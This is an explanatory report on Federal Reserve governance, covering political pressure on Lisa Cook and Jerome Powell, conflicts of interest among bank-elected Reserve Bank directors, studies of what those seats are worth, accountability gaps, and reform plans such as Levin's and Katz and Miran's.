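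ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes Cook's lawyer calling the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her. If it recommends dismissal and Trump dismisses her, the courts may have to decide whether the accusation counts as cause, a question they avoided in June. The member banks had no formal part in the dispute.

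### The investigation of Jerome Powell

In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, revealed that the central bank had received grand jury subpoenas about his testimony to Congress on a $2.5 billion renovation of its offices. Powell called the investigation a pretext for pressure to lower interest rates. A federal judge agreed and criticised the investigation as an unjustified act of intimidation, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026). The judge blocked the subpoenas in March, but Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor in charge, said she would appeal.

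The Senate then gave the White House a reason to stop the investigation. Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh, a former governor, to succeed Powell as chair. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would not vote for any Federal Reserve nominee until the investigation ended. Banking Dive explained that a "no" from Tillis would produce a tie if all 11 Democrats on the committee also opposed Warsh. Semafor reported that other Republican senators also let Trump know they wanted the investigation dropped. Pirro closed it on April 24 and left the matter to the Federal Reserve's inspector general. Two days later, Tillis withdrew his opposition to Warsh, according to Fortune (2026).

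The Senate's power to confirm nominees was the protection that worked best here, and a wholly public body could have it too. In the Federal Reserve it applies only to the public side, because the Senate does not confirm Reserve Bank presidents or directors. It was also fragile, because it depended on Tillis, who was retiring and did not have to face voters again. His vote was decisive only because the committee was closely divided. He used it to get the investigation closed, and the President then got the chair he wanted.

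The Federal Reserve's financial independence did not help Powell and may have made him easier to attack. Congress had not set the renovation's budget, so Powell could not cite congressional approval when the cost rose. A White House official told States Newsroom that taxpayers deserved answers. In September the inspector general found no evidence that Powell had committed a crime, but criticised the management of the renovation, whose cost had more than doubled. Trump asked the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, to review the findings. Blanche refused to reopen the case because poor oversight "isn't necessarily a crime" (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*).

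### The change of chair

Trump replaced Powell with Warsh as chair without breaking any rule. Governors serve for fourteen years, but a chair serves for only four, so almost every President can choose one. John Fetterman was the only Democratic senator who voted to confirm Warsh. In Drechsel's data, the chair is the official whom Presidents have contacted most, which suggests how much the power to choose one matters. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a political opponent, has called Warsh a "sock puppet" of the administration. Her remark is not evidence of how he will act, but neither long terms nor for-cause protection would prevent him from following the White House.

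His colleagues could still outvote him, and Powell helped keep that possible by staying on as a governor. Powell's fourteen-year term, which lasts until January 2028, gave him the right to stay, although doing so broke with custom. He first said he would remain until the investigation was "well and truly over", and later said that the administration's wider legal campaign had left him "no choice but to stay". Trump had threatened to fire him if he stayed, and in the autumn of 2026 again called on him to resign.

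Custom has also failed to keep the White House and the Board separate. Katz and Miran recommended in 2024 that Congress ban officials from moving between the executive branch and the Federal Reserve. Congress did not enact a ban, and in 2025 Miran joined the Board while on leave from his White House job.

After the November 2026 congressional elections, Warren is due to chair the Banking Committee, which must approve nominees before the full Senate votes. Irwin suggests that Powell and two other governors from the Biden years, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson, may feel freer to leave if they trust the new Senate to reject nominees who would not respect the Fed's independence. The value of a governor's long term therefore depends partly on who controls the Senate when that term ends.

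### The reappointment of the Reserve Bank presidents

In December 2025, the governors voted on whether to reappoint the Reserve Bank presidents. This was the best chance for the Federal Reserve's private member banks to check political control, but the directors they elect could not overrule the governors. Whether the presidents kept their jobs therefore depended on who sat on the public Board.

Cook still had her vote because of the September court order. If her removal had taken effect and the Senate had quickly confirmed a replacement, Trump's appointees could have held four of the seven seats. They might have approved the Reserve Bank presidents anyway, as the three already on the Board evidently did. The unanimous vote may reflect a custom of leaving competent presidents in place, or a shared wish to protect the institution.

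If the governors had refused, the directors could still have kept White House allies out of these jobs by proposing only independent candidates, though at the risk of leaving the jobs vacant. Directors appointed by state governors, as in Katz and Miran's plan, could have done the same.

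## Do the bankers' seats give banks influence over their own regulator?

Bank-elected directors cannot overrule the governors on who runs a Reserve Bank. But a seat on its board might still help a director's own bank, because Reserve Bank staff examine many of the banks in the district. Investors seem to value these seats, and directors get briefings that other bankers do not. There is much less evidence that a director has ever changed how the Federal Reserve treated his bank.

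### What a director can and cannot do

Since 2010, Class A directors have had no vote on a Reserve Bank's president, who is in charge of the examiners. Adams (2017), in *Good News for Some Banks*, notes that a Senate reform bill of November 2009 would have gone further and ended banks' power to choose any directors. The Federal Reserve's own rules also bar Class A directors from the search committee for a president, but let them give it their opinion of a candidate, as any other banker may.

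Bankers still take part indirectly in choosing Reserve Bank presidents. Congress excluded the bankers who serve as Class A directors from the vote, but Class C directors cast half the votes, and many Reserve Banks give Class A directors a role in selecting them. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes for Selecting Certain Federal Reserve Bank Leaders*, published in September 2026, reported that nine of the twelve Reserve Banks let Class A directors help recruit Class C directors or approve the nominees, and warned that this might give member banks undue influence. The Board agreed to decide whether Class A directors should have any role, and its staff plan to propose new rules by mid-2027.

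Bankers do not seem to have used this influence to install their own people. Hayes (2019), in *Insider Interest, Not Industry Influence*, surveyed past appointments of Reserve Bank presidents and found that they favoured Federal Reserve insiders. This may be partly because a sitting president recommends the Class C candidates, who, once appointed, can vote on whether to reappoint him.

Early information may be a more practical benefit. The inspector general found that directors had received briefings before FOMC meetings and joined calls about the meetings afterwards. At one Reserve Bank, the president updated the directors the day after a meeting and discussed where inflation was heading. A director who learned confidential information could profit from it. The Board's staff replied that policy forbids giving directors confidential information about the FOMC, and that the briefings contain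 none. The inspector general accepted that this was probably true most of the time and did not document a leak.

The barriers to bankers' influence are strongest around decisions on individual banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, described these barriers in *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011). Directors have no part in setting a bank's examination rating or in enforcement against it, and examiners report to the governors through the Reserve Bank's president. If a director's bank applies to buy another bank, the governors decide. Reserve Bank boards do not approve loans to banks. Some ratify them afterwards, and Class A directors leave the discussion if their own bank has borrowed. The governors can also dismiss a director.

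But GAO also found gaps. Directors voted on parts of the supervision department's budget and staffing, although some Reserve Banks kept Class A directors out of those votes. Bankers also helped evaluate the Reserve Bank's president and set his pay, which could make a president reluctant to upset them even if nobody asked for a favour. And a director could still talk to Reserve Bank staff about his own bank when acting as its executive. Officials told GAO they handled such requests like any other bank's.

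Federal law makes it a crime for a Reserve Bank director to take part in a matter that affects their finances, but it exempts monetary policy, discount rates and many loans. In 2011 the Reserve Banks relied on directors to report their own conflicts and did not ask them to disclose their investments. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that several AI proposals copy, required its directors to disclose their investments every year.

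### Friedman, Dimon and Silicon Valley Bank

Stephen Friedman became chair of the New York Reserve Bank's board in January 2008. He had once chaired Goldman Sachs and was still one of its directors and shareholders. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank, which the Federal Reserve did not supervise. That September, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company and came under Federal Reserve supervision. This made Friedman ineligible for his seat, because Federal Reserve Board policy bars Class C directors like Friedman from owning shares in a bank holding company.

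In October the New York Reserve Bank asked the governors to waive the rule. Its board already had one vacancy, and by late November its president, Timothy Geithner, was about to leave for the Treasury. As chair, Friedman would lead the search for Geithner's successor, who would oversee Goldman's examiners. The governors granted the waiver in January 2009 without knowing that Friedman had meanwhile acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan. He resigned in May.

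Friedman had a clear conflict of interest, and the waiver was decided in his favour. There is no comparable evidence that he won anything for Goldman. The governors, rather than the New York board, ruled on Goldman's application to become a bank holding company, because a Goldman director sat on that board. The governors had appointed Friedman to represent the public, so abolishing the bankers' seats would not have prevented his conflict of interest.

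Another New York director, Richard Fuld, was chief executive of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. As Lehman weakened in 2008, Reserve Bank officials worried that keeping him on the board would look bad and that a public resignation might hasten the firm's collapse. He resigned from the board before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. A Lehman subsidiary had borrowed from one of the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes, but having its chief executive on the board did not save the company.

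Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, held a Class A seat on the New York Fed's board while his bank borrowed from several emergency programmes. JPMorgan was also a clearing bank for some of them, handling payments between the parties. It would probably have got this work without Dimon's seat, because only two firms offered the service and the Federal Reserve used both.

Dimon also bought JPMorgan shares while he was a director. Adams found that he bought 500,000 on January 16, 2009, and 360,000 more over two days in July 2012. The New York directors held two closed meetings the day before the 2009 purchase. Dimon attended neither, but he had been at a board meeting six days earlier. Attendance records cannot establish whether he bought because he had learned something useful there or simply because he thought his own bank's shares were cheap.

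Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, won a contested election in 2018 to the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which directly supervised his bank. He held the seat until his bank failed in March 2023. The candidate he beat worked for a national bank, which a different agency supervised. In *A Directorship at a Federal Reserve Bank Is Good News for Banks* (ProMarket, 2023), Adams recounted the election and argued that the Federal Reserve had to explain how a bank led by one of its own directors could fail under its supervision.

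That is a fair demand, but the failure does not show that examiners went easy on the bank because of Becker. Supervisors can miss problems at a bank with no seat. Becker sold a large amount of stock days before the collapse, but as chief executive he already knew his bank's condition, so the sale is not evidence that he learned anything from the Federal Reserve. To show that his seat mattered, investigators would need evidence that supervisors held back because of him, or that they treated similar banks without seats more strictly.

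### What the 2011 review found

Congress ordered GAO's review in the Dodd-Frank Act, after news that directors' companies had borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. Investigators read three years of minutes from all twelve Reserve Banks and interviewed directors of every class. They also surveyed the 105 directors who had served throughout 2010, and 91 replied.

GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors, from nine Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that used the emergency programmes. Fifteen were Class A directors. It found no evidence that any board had helped to authorise a programme, set its terms or approve a borrower. Directors' companies borrowed on the same terms as everyone else, and boards seem to have discussed the programmes after they were publicly announced.

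American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* reports that Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, welcomed the finding that there was no evidence of special treatment. The review was reassuring about formal decisions, but informal contact is harder to trace because minutes do not record phone calls. During the crisis, a former New York director called several staff members he knew at the Reserve Bank while his company was negotiating with it over assets from the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. The New York Reserve Bank later began recording such contacts.

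Staff had also consulted some directors' companies as they designed the programmes. One was General Electric, whose chief executive was a Class B director. The company was among the largest issuers of commercial paper, the short-term corporate debt that one programme was meant to support. New York Fed officials said they had consulted companies whether or not those companies had a director on the board. That is believable given General Electric's size, but the company still had a chance to comment on a programme that could help it.

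GAO recommended that Reserve Banks look more widely for directors, write down what directors may do in supervision, set up a formal process for waivers and disclose them where appropriate, and publish their bylaws and ethics policies. The Board agreed to all four recommendations, none of which would have taken a seat away from a banker.

### Do banks with seats do better?

A few famous cases cannot show what a seat usually does for a bank. Adams studied Reserve Bank elections from 1990 to 2009 and compared companies' share prices with what the wider market's movements would predict. In 104 elections of bankers from publicly traded companies, the banker's company gained about 1 percent relative to that prediction over the three days around the election. When banks elected a Class B director, who could not be a banker, shares in the director's employer fell by about 0.6 percent on the same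 measure. The gains for bankers' companies were larger in New York and during the financial crisis. Lamont Black and Jennifer Dlugosz later found the same 1 percent gain.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have expected inside information, gentle supervision or just prestige. Adams thinks prestige is unlikely because companies' places on *Fortune* magazine's lists of admired companies explained little of the gain. The timing of the gain raises another doubt, because about two thirds of the elections for bankers' seats had only one candidate, so the winner was obvious before the vote. But Adams points out that Reserve Banks sent the nominations only to banks in their districts, so other investors may have learned the news later.

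Adams also looked at what happened to a company's shares in the three days from the date a director reported buying some.

| Director's class | Share price change when the director was off the board | Share price change when the director was on the board |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1% | +1.4% |
| B and C | +1.3% | −0.1% |

Investors seem to have thought that bankers on the board knew something other investors didn't. Because Adams compared purchases by the same people at different times, permanent differences between directors cannot explain the whole pattern. But only 22 directors across all classes bought their employers' shares while they served, so a few unusual purchases could have a large effect on the results. Without Dimon's, the Class A figure falls from 1.4 to 1 percent.

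The evidence on supervision is less convincing. Adams found that banks were less likely to receive a severe enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order, while one of their executives was a director. After the directorship ended, enforcement actions became more common, but mostly the milder kinds. These banks may have taken more risk because they expected leniency, and then received it. Another possibility is that the Federal Reserve encourages directors from troubled firms to resign, which would make severe penalties rarer during directorships even if examiners treated every bank alike.

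Banks that win seats also differ from other banks beforehand. Adams found that they were larger and more likely to have had an executive in the leadership of the main bankers' lobby. In a simple comparison, the effects of size or political skill could therefore look like effects of a seat.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019) tried to address this problem in *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?*, which tests whether connected banks pass more of their risk to taxpayers. Deposit insurance makes this possible. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $90 of insured deposits. If it makes a risky loan that pays off, its shareholders keep the profit. If its assets fall to $80, the shareholders lose their $10 and the insurer covers the other $10 owed to depositors. This protection subsidizes shareholders, and the subsidy is worth more when the bank's assets are riskier. Supervisors can offset it by making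 a bank rely less on borrowed money as its risk increases.

Lim and colleagues estimated the subsidy's value from share prices and accounts, and then in effect fitted this equation:

subsidy = a + b × risk + c × (risk × new connection) + other factors

If *c* is positive, a bank that has just gained a connection to the Federal Reserve gets a larger subsidy for extra risk than other banks do. The sample covered 411 publicly traded bank companies from 2002 to 2013. A bank had one connection for each board member who had ever been a Reserve Bank director or sat on one of the Federal Reserve's advisory councils.

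Lim and colleagues found that *c* was positive and calculated that a new connection increased a bank's gain from taking risk by 17.3 percent, while losing one reduced it by 15.9 percent. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because they got the 17.3 percent by comparing *c* with *b*, and in that version of the model *b* was negative and could have been due to chance. Other results fit their account. Lending and bad loans grew faster at newly connected banks, yet the banks' shares became no more volatile and their depositors did not demand higher interest, which suggests that someone else was bearing the risk.

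The calculation compares each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. But a bank might still recruit a well-connected director just as it plans to expand, so Lim and colleagues looked at seven Reserve Bank presidents who retired on schedule, at times the banks could hardly have influenced. They compared 26 banks whose board members had served alongside the departing president with 88 unconnected banks in the same districts. The connected banks' gain from taking risk fell after the retirement, mainly in the second year. This suggests that personal relationships matter, but the sample is small, and Lim and colleagues say they cannot prove cause and effect.

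They found broadly similar results when they counted directors and advisory council members separately. Advisory council members have no vote, so influence may come from regular contact with officials. If so, giving AI companies advisory seats instead of votes would not be enough to remove industry influence from a body that allocates computing power.

Cooper (2024), in *Banking on trust*, found little sign of extra risk at banks whose managers were Reserve Bank directors in 2023. There was only limited evidence that their capital or borrowing differed from that of similar banks, although they increased their holdings of bonds they planned to keep until repayment, while the similar banks reduced theirs. With only 70 banks and a short period, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It was also narrower in scope, since a bank with ordinary capital ratios can still receive a larger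 subsidy if its assets are riskier.

### Are the seats worth having for local knowledge?

The Federal Reserve defends the seats mainly by arguing that directors know things that statistics miss. The Richmond Fed describes directors as a source of experience from institutions and communities around the country. Directors regularly tell Reserve Bank presidents about credit conditions in their districts, according to Reuters (2025). They do seem to provide information that is not public. When the New York Reserve Bank publishes its board's minutes, it blacks out directors' views of the economy, partly because those views can include commercial secrets.

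But a central bank can get such information without giving bankers seats. New York Fed staff consulted many companies that had no director on the board as they designed the emergency programmes. Australia's central bank forbids its board members to work for private financial companies in the country. The knowledge of the Reserve Banks' boards has also been uneven. In 2010, 56 of the 91 Reserve Bank directors who answered GAO's survey had experience in financial markets, while labour and consumer groups had less representation than other parts of the economy.

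*When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?* uses the yearly rotation of votes among Reserve Bank presidents to test how regional input affected policy at 472 meetings between 1969 and 2019. Presidents without a vote still take part in the discussion, so if presidents were only giving the committee a better picture of the economy, conditions in non-voting districts should affect interest rates too. The study found no such effect. At some meetings, however, conditions in voting districts did affect rates, even after allowing for national conditions and staff forecasts. This looks more like presidents voting for their own regions than sharing what they know. The study concerns presidents, not the bankers on their boards, but it weakens the claim that regional input necessarily improves national decisions.

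### Do the seats win banks' consent?

The other argument for industry seats is that banks accept an institution more readily if they help to run it. This mattered in 1913, when supporters of the Federal Reserve Act needed bankers to accept a new central bank. It matters less now for national banks, which have to join and which do not elect the leaders of their main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. State-chartered banks can stay out, so a vote might help to attract them, although they may have other reasons to join.

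The elections are also a weak form of consent, because small banks outside the leading circles of the banking associations often have no choice of candidate. In Adams's data, 102 of 149 elections for Class A seats and 138 of 150 for Class B seats had only one candidate. Almost half of the nominees for bankers' seats had held a leadership position in a banking association, and no candidate who was a leader of the national association at the time faced an opponent. Adams cites a 1937 study that found much the same pattern and concluded that local banking associations controlled the nominations.

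Seats that reassure bankers can also reduce public trust in the Federal Reserve. Fed Up, a progressive coalition, has called for a ban on directors with direct ties to banking and finance, according to the Richmond Fed. GAO warned that directors' links to financial firms put the Reserve Banks' reputation at risk, though it found no evidence that those links had changed a lending decision.

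## Who answers when the Federal Reserve fails?

The governors can dismiss a Reserve Bank director whose conflicts of interest damage the Federal Reserve's reputation. It is harder to say who should lose their job over high inflation or the failure of a bank the Federal Reserve supervised. The answer depends on the kind of decision involved.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can demand an explanation | Who can overrule it | Who can dismiss the people responsible |
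|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Mostly the FOMC | Congress | The FOMC at a later meeting, or Congress by passing a law | The President can remove governors for cause, and the governors can remove Reserve Bank presidents |
| Supervision of a bank | The governors set policy, and Reserve Bank staff examine banks | Congress, GAO and the inspector general | The governors, or a court if the bank challenges a penalty | The same people, and each Reserve Bank can dismiss its own examiners |
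| A Reserve Bank president's conduct | The president, within ethics rules | The bank's directors, the governors and the inspector general | The governors or the FOMC, by tightening the rules | The governors or the bank's directors |

### Blame for inflation and for a failed bank

Up to twelve people share responsibility for interest rates. After each meeting, the Federal Reserve publishes how each of them voted but withholds the full transcript for five years, according to Fortune's *Former Top Yellen Advisor Says Regional Feds Should Be Public* (2016). The chair also testifies to Congress twice a year.

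Getting Federal Reserve officials to explain a failure is therefore easier than penalizing them for it. In 2021 they called rising inflation "transitory", but it rose to its highest level in four decades. Katz and Miran point out that no Federal Reserve leader resigned or lost a job over this. Elected officials did have one chance to impose a penalty. In May 2022, with inflation above 8 percent, the Senate could have refused to confirm Powell for a second term as chair, but it confirmed him.

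It is less clear who answers for failures of supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the San Francisco Reserve Bank's staff had been examining it under the governors' policies. Since 2010, one governor, the vice chair for supervision, has had the job of recommending those policies and overseeing how staff apply them. Powell said he respected the authority Congress had given this post, and he largely left supervision to Michael Barr, who held the post at the time. Barr blamed some of the failures on his predecessor, an appointee of the other party. He also led the Federal Reserve's main review of the collapse, though the inspector general published a separate one. Mary Daly was still president of the San Francisco Reserve Bank a year after the collapse.

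Katz and Miran conclude that voters had no recourse. That is nearly right, although the governors, whom the President appoints, could have removed her. But they had also set the policies her staff applied, so dismissing her would have raised questions about their own part in the failure.

This kind of diffuse responsibility is different from a useful check. The governors must approve or reject each candidate for Reserve Bank president, and anyone can later ask them why. At Silicon Valley Bank, several officials contributed to the outcome, and each could plausibly blame another. The problem was worse before 1935 because officials disagreed about which of them had the authority to act at all. Removing every overlap would remove the checks too. A better test is whether, after a failure, an investigator could name someone who had the power to prevent it and did not use it.

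### Are the Reserve Banks part of the government?

Courts treat the Reserve Banks as part of the government for some purposes and as private companies for others, which makes that investigator's job harder.

In 1979, a vehicle belonging to the Los Angeles branch of the San Francisco Reserve Bank injured John Lewis. He sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for the negligence of federal employees. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Lewis v. United States* (1982) because a Reserve Bank is not a federal agency under that law.

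The most important test in Judge Poole's opinion was whether the federal government controls a body's "day to day operation". Each Reserve Bank has its own directors, hires and fires its staff outside the civil service system, buys its own liability insurance and receives no money from Congress. After the ruling, Lewis could still sue the Reserve Bank itself under state law, and Poole noted that the Reserve Banks had plenty of money and insurance to pay a successful claim.

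The opinion is poor evidence that bankers own and run the Federal Reserve, though people who think so like to quote its description of the Reserve Banks as "independent, privately owned and locally controlled corporations". The court was deciding who pays for a road accident. Poole also wrote that each Reserve Bank makes its own decisions about buying and selling securities, which had not been true since the 1930s.

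Other laws use other tests, and the answer changes with them.

| Legal question | Does a Reserve Bank count as part of the government? |
|---|---|
| Can an accident victim sue the United States? | No |
| Can a state tax it? | It is generally exempt, as a federal instrumentality |
| Can its employee be a "public official" under the federal bribery law? | Yes, if the job involves recommending how to spend federal funds |
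| Do federal pay rules protect its contractors' workers? | Yes |
| Is a false application for an emergency loan a fraud on the United States? | Yes |
| Must it release records under the Freedom of Information Act? | No |

The answer on contractors' workers comes from the Department of Justice's *Service Contract Act of 1965* (1978), an opinion for the Labor Secretary, and the answer on emergency loans comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Wells Fargo* (2019). In the latter case, two former employees of banking companies alleged that Wachovia and Wells Fargo had misrepresented their finances during the 2008 crisis to borrow at rates meant for sound banks. Wachovia borrowed $29 billion on a single day in October 2008. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue over such frauds on the government's behalf, but only if the government was the victim.

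The Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond told the court that they did not make these loans as agents of any government entity. The Justice Department and the Board added that the Reserve Banks do not lend on the Board's behalf. The Second Circuit agreed that Reserve Bank staff are not federal officers or employees. But it held that the Reserve Banks make emergency loans as agents of the United States, under powers that Congress gave them and can take away. Profits on the loans go to the Treasury, so a bank that pays too little interest takes money from the public. The judges did not decide whether the allegations were true, and they limited their ruling to this law.

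The court also noted that, besides removing a Reserve Bank's officers, the Board can examine its books, make it write off bad assets, suspend its operations and take it over. The governors could therefore usually have stopped whatever a Reserve Bank did.

The separation between the Board and the Reserve Banks can also defeat a claim against the Board, so someone with a grievance against the Federal Reserve can lose by suing the wrong part of it. A Department of Justice brief describes a case in which someone with a contract claim against the Board tried to rely on a statute that opens federal courts to cases involving Reserve Banks. The court rejected the argument because the Board is a "clearly separate" body.

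### What outsiders can inspect

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request, with exceptions for matters such as national security and trade secrets. It covers the Board but not the Reserve Banks. Katz and Miran complain that the Federal Reserve exploits this gap by passing sensitive requests to a Reserve Bank, which promises to respect the "spirit" of the law but can withhold whatever it likes.

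This protection can extend to Reserve Bank records that the Board holds. Laurence Ball sued for such records, and according to *Making the Federal Reserve Fully Public* (Haedtler, Levin and Wilson, 2016), the Board won by arguing that it had to protect Reserve Banks' confidential information, as any regulator protects a private bank's. The court accepted that a Reserve Bank might be less "cooperative and forthright" with the Board if it could not count on secrecy. That worry is sensible for a commercial bank, which can lose customers if its weaknesses become public, but strange for an institution that does public work and whose officers the Board can dismiss.

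Outside auditors also face limits. An accounting firm audits the Reserve Banks' financial statements every year, contrary to the popular claim that nobody audits the Federal Reserve. Since 1978 federal law has let GAO audit the Board and the Reserve Banks, but not their deliberations and decisions on monetary policy, the trades that the FOMC orders or dealings with foreign central banks. The Dodd-Frank Act later allowed GAO to review emergency lending. GAO can therefore investigate whether a crisis programme favoured certain borrowers, but not whether the FOMC should have raised interest rates in 2021.

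Defenders of this exemption fear that members of Congress would order an audit after every unpopular decision, and that officials would start voting with the audit in mind. Haedtler and colleagues want GAO to review the Federal Reserve every year, including its monetary policy. They argue that outside reviews increase public trust, which helps a central bank resist politicians. One of their examples is the Bank of England, whose Independent Evaluation Office reports to the bank's Court of Directors. This supports regular reviews, but the office is part of the central bank, whereas GAO works for Congress. Starting GAO's review a few years after each decision would address more of the defenders' objection, but the review would come too late to affect many of the officials concerned.

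The inspector general can investigate the Board, the tasks it delegates to Reserve Banks and its oversight of them. He has used this authority to review the selection of Reserve Bank directors and the renovation of the Board's offices. But he cannot punish anyone, and the Board appoints him, which is why Katz and Miran say that monetary policy is not subject to "a fully independent inspector general".

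### The trades of 2021

In September 2021, the press reported on financial disclosures showing that two Reserve Bank presidents had traded actively in 2020, while the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily in financial markets. Robert Kaplan of Dallas had made many trades worth more than $1 million each in the shares of individual companies. Eric Rosengren of Boston had made smaller trades, some in companies that invest in property and mortgages. Their Reserve Banks said the trades complied with the ethics rules.

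The two presidents first promised to sell their individual stocks. The criticism continued, and on September 27 both announced they were leaving. Kaplan said the attention to his trades risked becoming a distraction, while Rosengren cited his health. The governors and each bank's directors had the power to dismiss them, but the resignations meant neither group had to decide whether to do so.

Powell had already ordered a review of the ethics rules. The Board announced stricter ones in October, and the FOMC adopted them in February 2022. Governors, Reserve Bank presidents and senior staff may no longer buy shares in individual companies or hold individual bonds. They need approval and must give 45 days' notice before buying or selling investments that are still allowed, such as broad mutual funds. They must keep what they buy for at least a year, and they may not trade when markets are under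 heavy stress.

The inspector general reported on the two presidents in January 2024, more than two years after they left. He found that their trading had created the appearance of a conflict of interest but had not broken the law.

Responsibility was unusually clear in this case because each president had made his own trades and was named on the disclosure form. The Reserve Banks' private status did not stop the chair from ordering a review or the FOMC from imposing rules on all twelve presidents. Oversight was weak earlier, when the only people checking the trades worked for the presidents who had made them. Reporters, rather than the ethics officials, prompted the review by using disclosure forms that anyone could request.

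Katz and Miran consider the two Reserve Bank presidents' improprieties minor, and find it perverse that those two left while officials who misjudged inflation, and did the public far more harm, kept their jobs. The comparison is fair, but the difference has a reason. An outsider can check a trade against a rule on the day it happens, whereas a forecast looks foolish only after it fails. A U.S. President who could dismiss officials for mistakes could also call any high interest rate a mistake. It is safer to let elected officials judge the record when a term ends, provided that they do judge it.

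### Levin's plan to make the Reserve Banks public

Haedtler and colleagues describe the reappointment of Reserve Bank presidents as a formality. They note that boards have given new five-year terms to presidents who would reach the mandatory retirement age long before the terms ended. They also cite a study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which found that 17 of the 25 presidents since 1990 had come straight from a Reserve Bank's staff or board. When the Dallas and Philadelphia banks chose new presidents in 2015, both picked someone who had been involved in the search.

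In April 2016, Andrew Levin, a Dartmouth economist who had advised Janet Yellen when she was the Federal Reserve's vice chair, proposed a remedy through Fed Up, the coalition that wants bankers off the Reserve Banks' boards. He developed it that August with Jordan Haedtler, the coalition's campaign manager, and the economist Valerie Wilson. Each Reserve Bank would cancel its stock and refund the member banks by crediting their accounts. The Board of Governors would choose all nine of its directors in a recorded vote, from people nominated by a state governor or member of Congress in the district. Nobody from a financial institution that the Federal Reserve oversees could serve as a director. The directors would still choose the bank's president, but would take nominations from the public, publish the names of eligible candidates and hold public forums. The Freedom of Information Act would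 cover the whole Federal Reserve System.

The plan would also have saved money in 2016. Member banks collected about $540 million a year in dividends on $29.5 billion of paid-in stock. The same money would have earned them about $150 million in interest as ordinary balances at the Reserve Banks. But the saving depends on short-term interest rates staying below long-term ones. If balances paid 5 percent and ten-year Treasury notes yielded 4 percent, the plan would cost taxpayers about $250 million a year. Haedtler and colleagues treat the saving as a bonus and base their case on governance.

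Kaplan, then in his first year at the Dallas Fed, gave Fortune the Federal Reserve's usual answer. Bankers "haven't influenced me", he said, except by telling him what they were seeing in the economy. That may well be true, but the public had no way to check it, so it doesn't resolve the complaint about secrecy.

A better objection is that a President could appoint a majority of the governors in one four-year term, and that majority would then choose every new Reserve Bank director. Levin wanted every governor and Reserve Bank president to serve a single seven-year term, with the terms evenly staggered, so one of the seven governors' seats would open each year. Haedtler and colleagues could answer that governors have in practice served only about four years on average, so Presidents already fill seats quickly. But today the governors pick only three of each bank's nine directors, which makes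 Reserve Bank presidents a partial check on such a Board. Under the proposal, elected officials in the district would control the nominations, which would preserve some of this check, though the governors could pass over anyone they disliked.

Haedtler and colleagues use a similar argument against more centralised plans. Conti-Brown has proposed turning the Reserve Banks into branches of the Board, whose governors could hire and fire the Reserve Bank presidents. That would make it clear who was in charge, but the presidents would have less freedom to disagree. Another plan would have the President nominate the Reserve Bank presidents and the Senate confirm them, which could leave more seats empty for long periods.

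Congress could also adopt the most useful parts of Levin's plan separately. It could extend the Freedom of Information Act to the Reserve Banks, or require them to publish lists of candidates, without changing the rules for their stock.

### More presidential control, with a counterweight

Levin wanted to keep elected officials at a distance from monetary policy. Katz and Miran think a central bank with so much power over borrowers and banks needs to answer to voters, so they would accept political influence and balance it. Their 2024 plan would let the U.S. president remove Board members at will, but would give a majority on the FOMC to Reserve Bank presidents chosen by state appointees. They hoped this would also produce more open disagreement. When they wrote, no governor had dissented since 2005, though several have dissented since then.

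The plan is strongest on supervision and emergency lending, where it would make one person responsible for each. The vice chair for supervision would run bank regulation alone and report to the President. If the President declared a financial emergency, a new vice chair for crisis response would control lending to particular markets and companies. That authority would expire after three months unless Congress renewed it. A voter who blamed the Federal Reserve for a bank failure would know which official was responsible and which election mattered. However, a President could also pressure a single official to treat a friend's bank leniently, and no other governor would have to agree.

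The counterweight on interest rates is weaker than it looks. Katz and Miran would also let the President dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents at will, while still requiring the Board to approve their replacements. A determined President could dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents who opposed him and have a loyal Board reject every successor. Unless deputies could vote in their place, the governors would soon have a majority. Markets might react badly to such an attempt, and state appointees could keep proposing independent candidates, but the President could act without waiting for either.

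Katz and Miran's best reply was that their plan would provide a counterweight if the governors lost their legal protection, but the Supreme Court's ruling in Cook's case makes a counterweight less urgent. They also admit that a landslide election could give one party control of both the White House and most of the states. Because announcing the plan abruptly could push up long-term interest rates, they would apply at-will removal only to the successors of current officials.

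### Making officials follow a rule

Both of those plans change who makes the decisions. Anthony, Kedia and Michel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, a Cato Institute book, would limit what the decision-makers can do. Congress would require the FOMC to set interest rates by a published formula. The best-known example, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, is:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

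The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. With inflation at 4 percent and no gap, the formula gives an interest rate of 7 percent.

The FOMC would choose its own rule and could revise it regularly, perhaps every five years. It could depart from the rule in an emergency such as the pandemic if it explained why to Congress. Anthony and colleagues take this arrangement from a 2015 bill. They argue that a rule would make policy predictable and give officials a defence against a President who wanted lower rates. Congress could also hold the FOMC to account more precisely, by asking why it had set a rate of 5 percent when its own formula gave 7.

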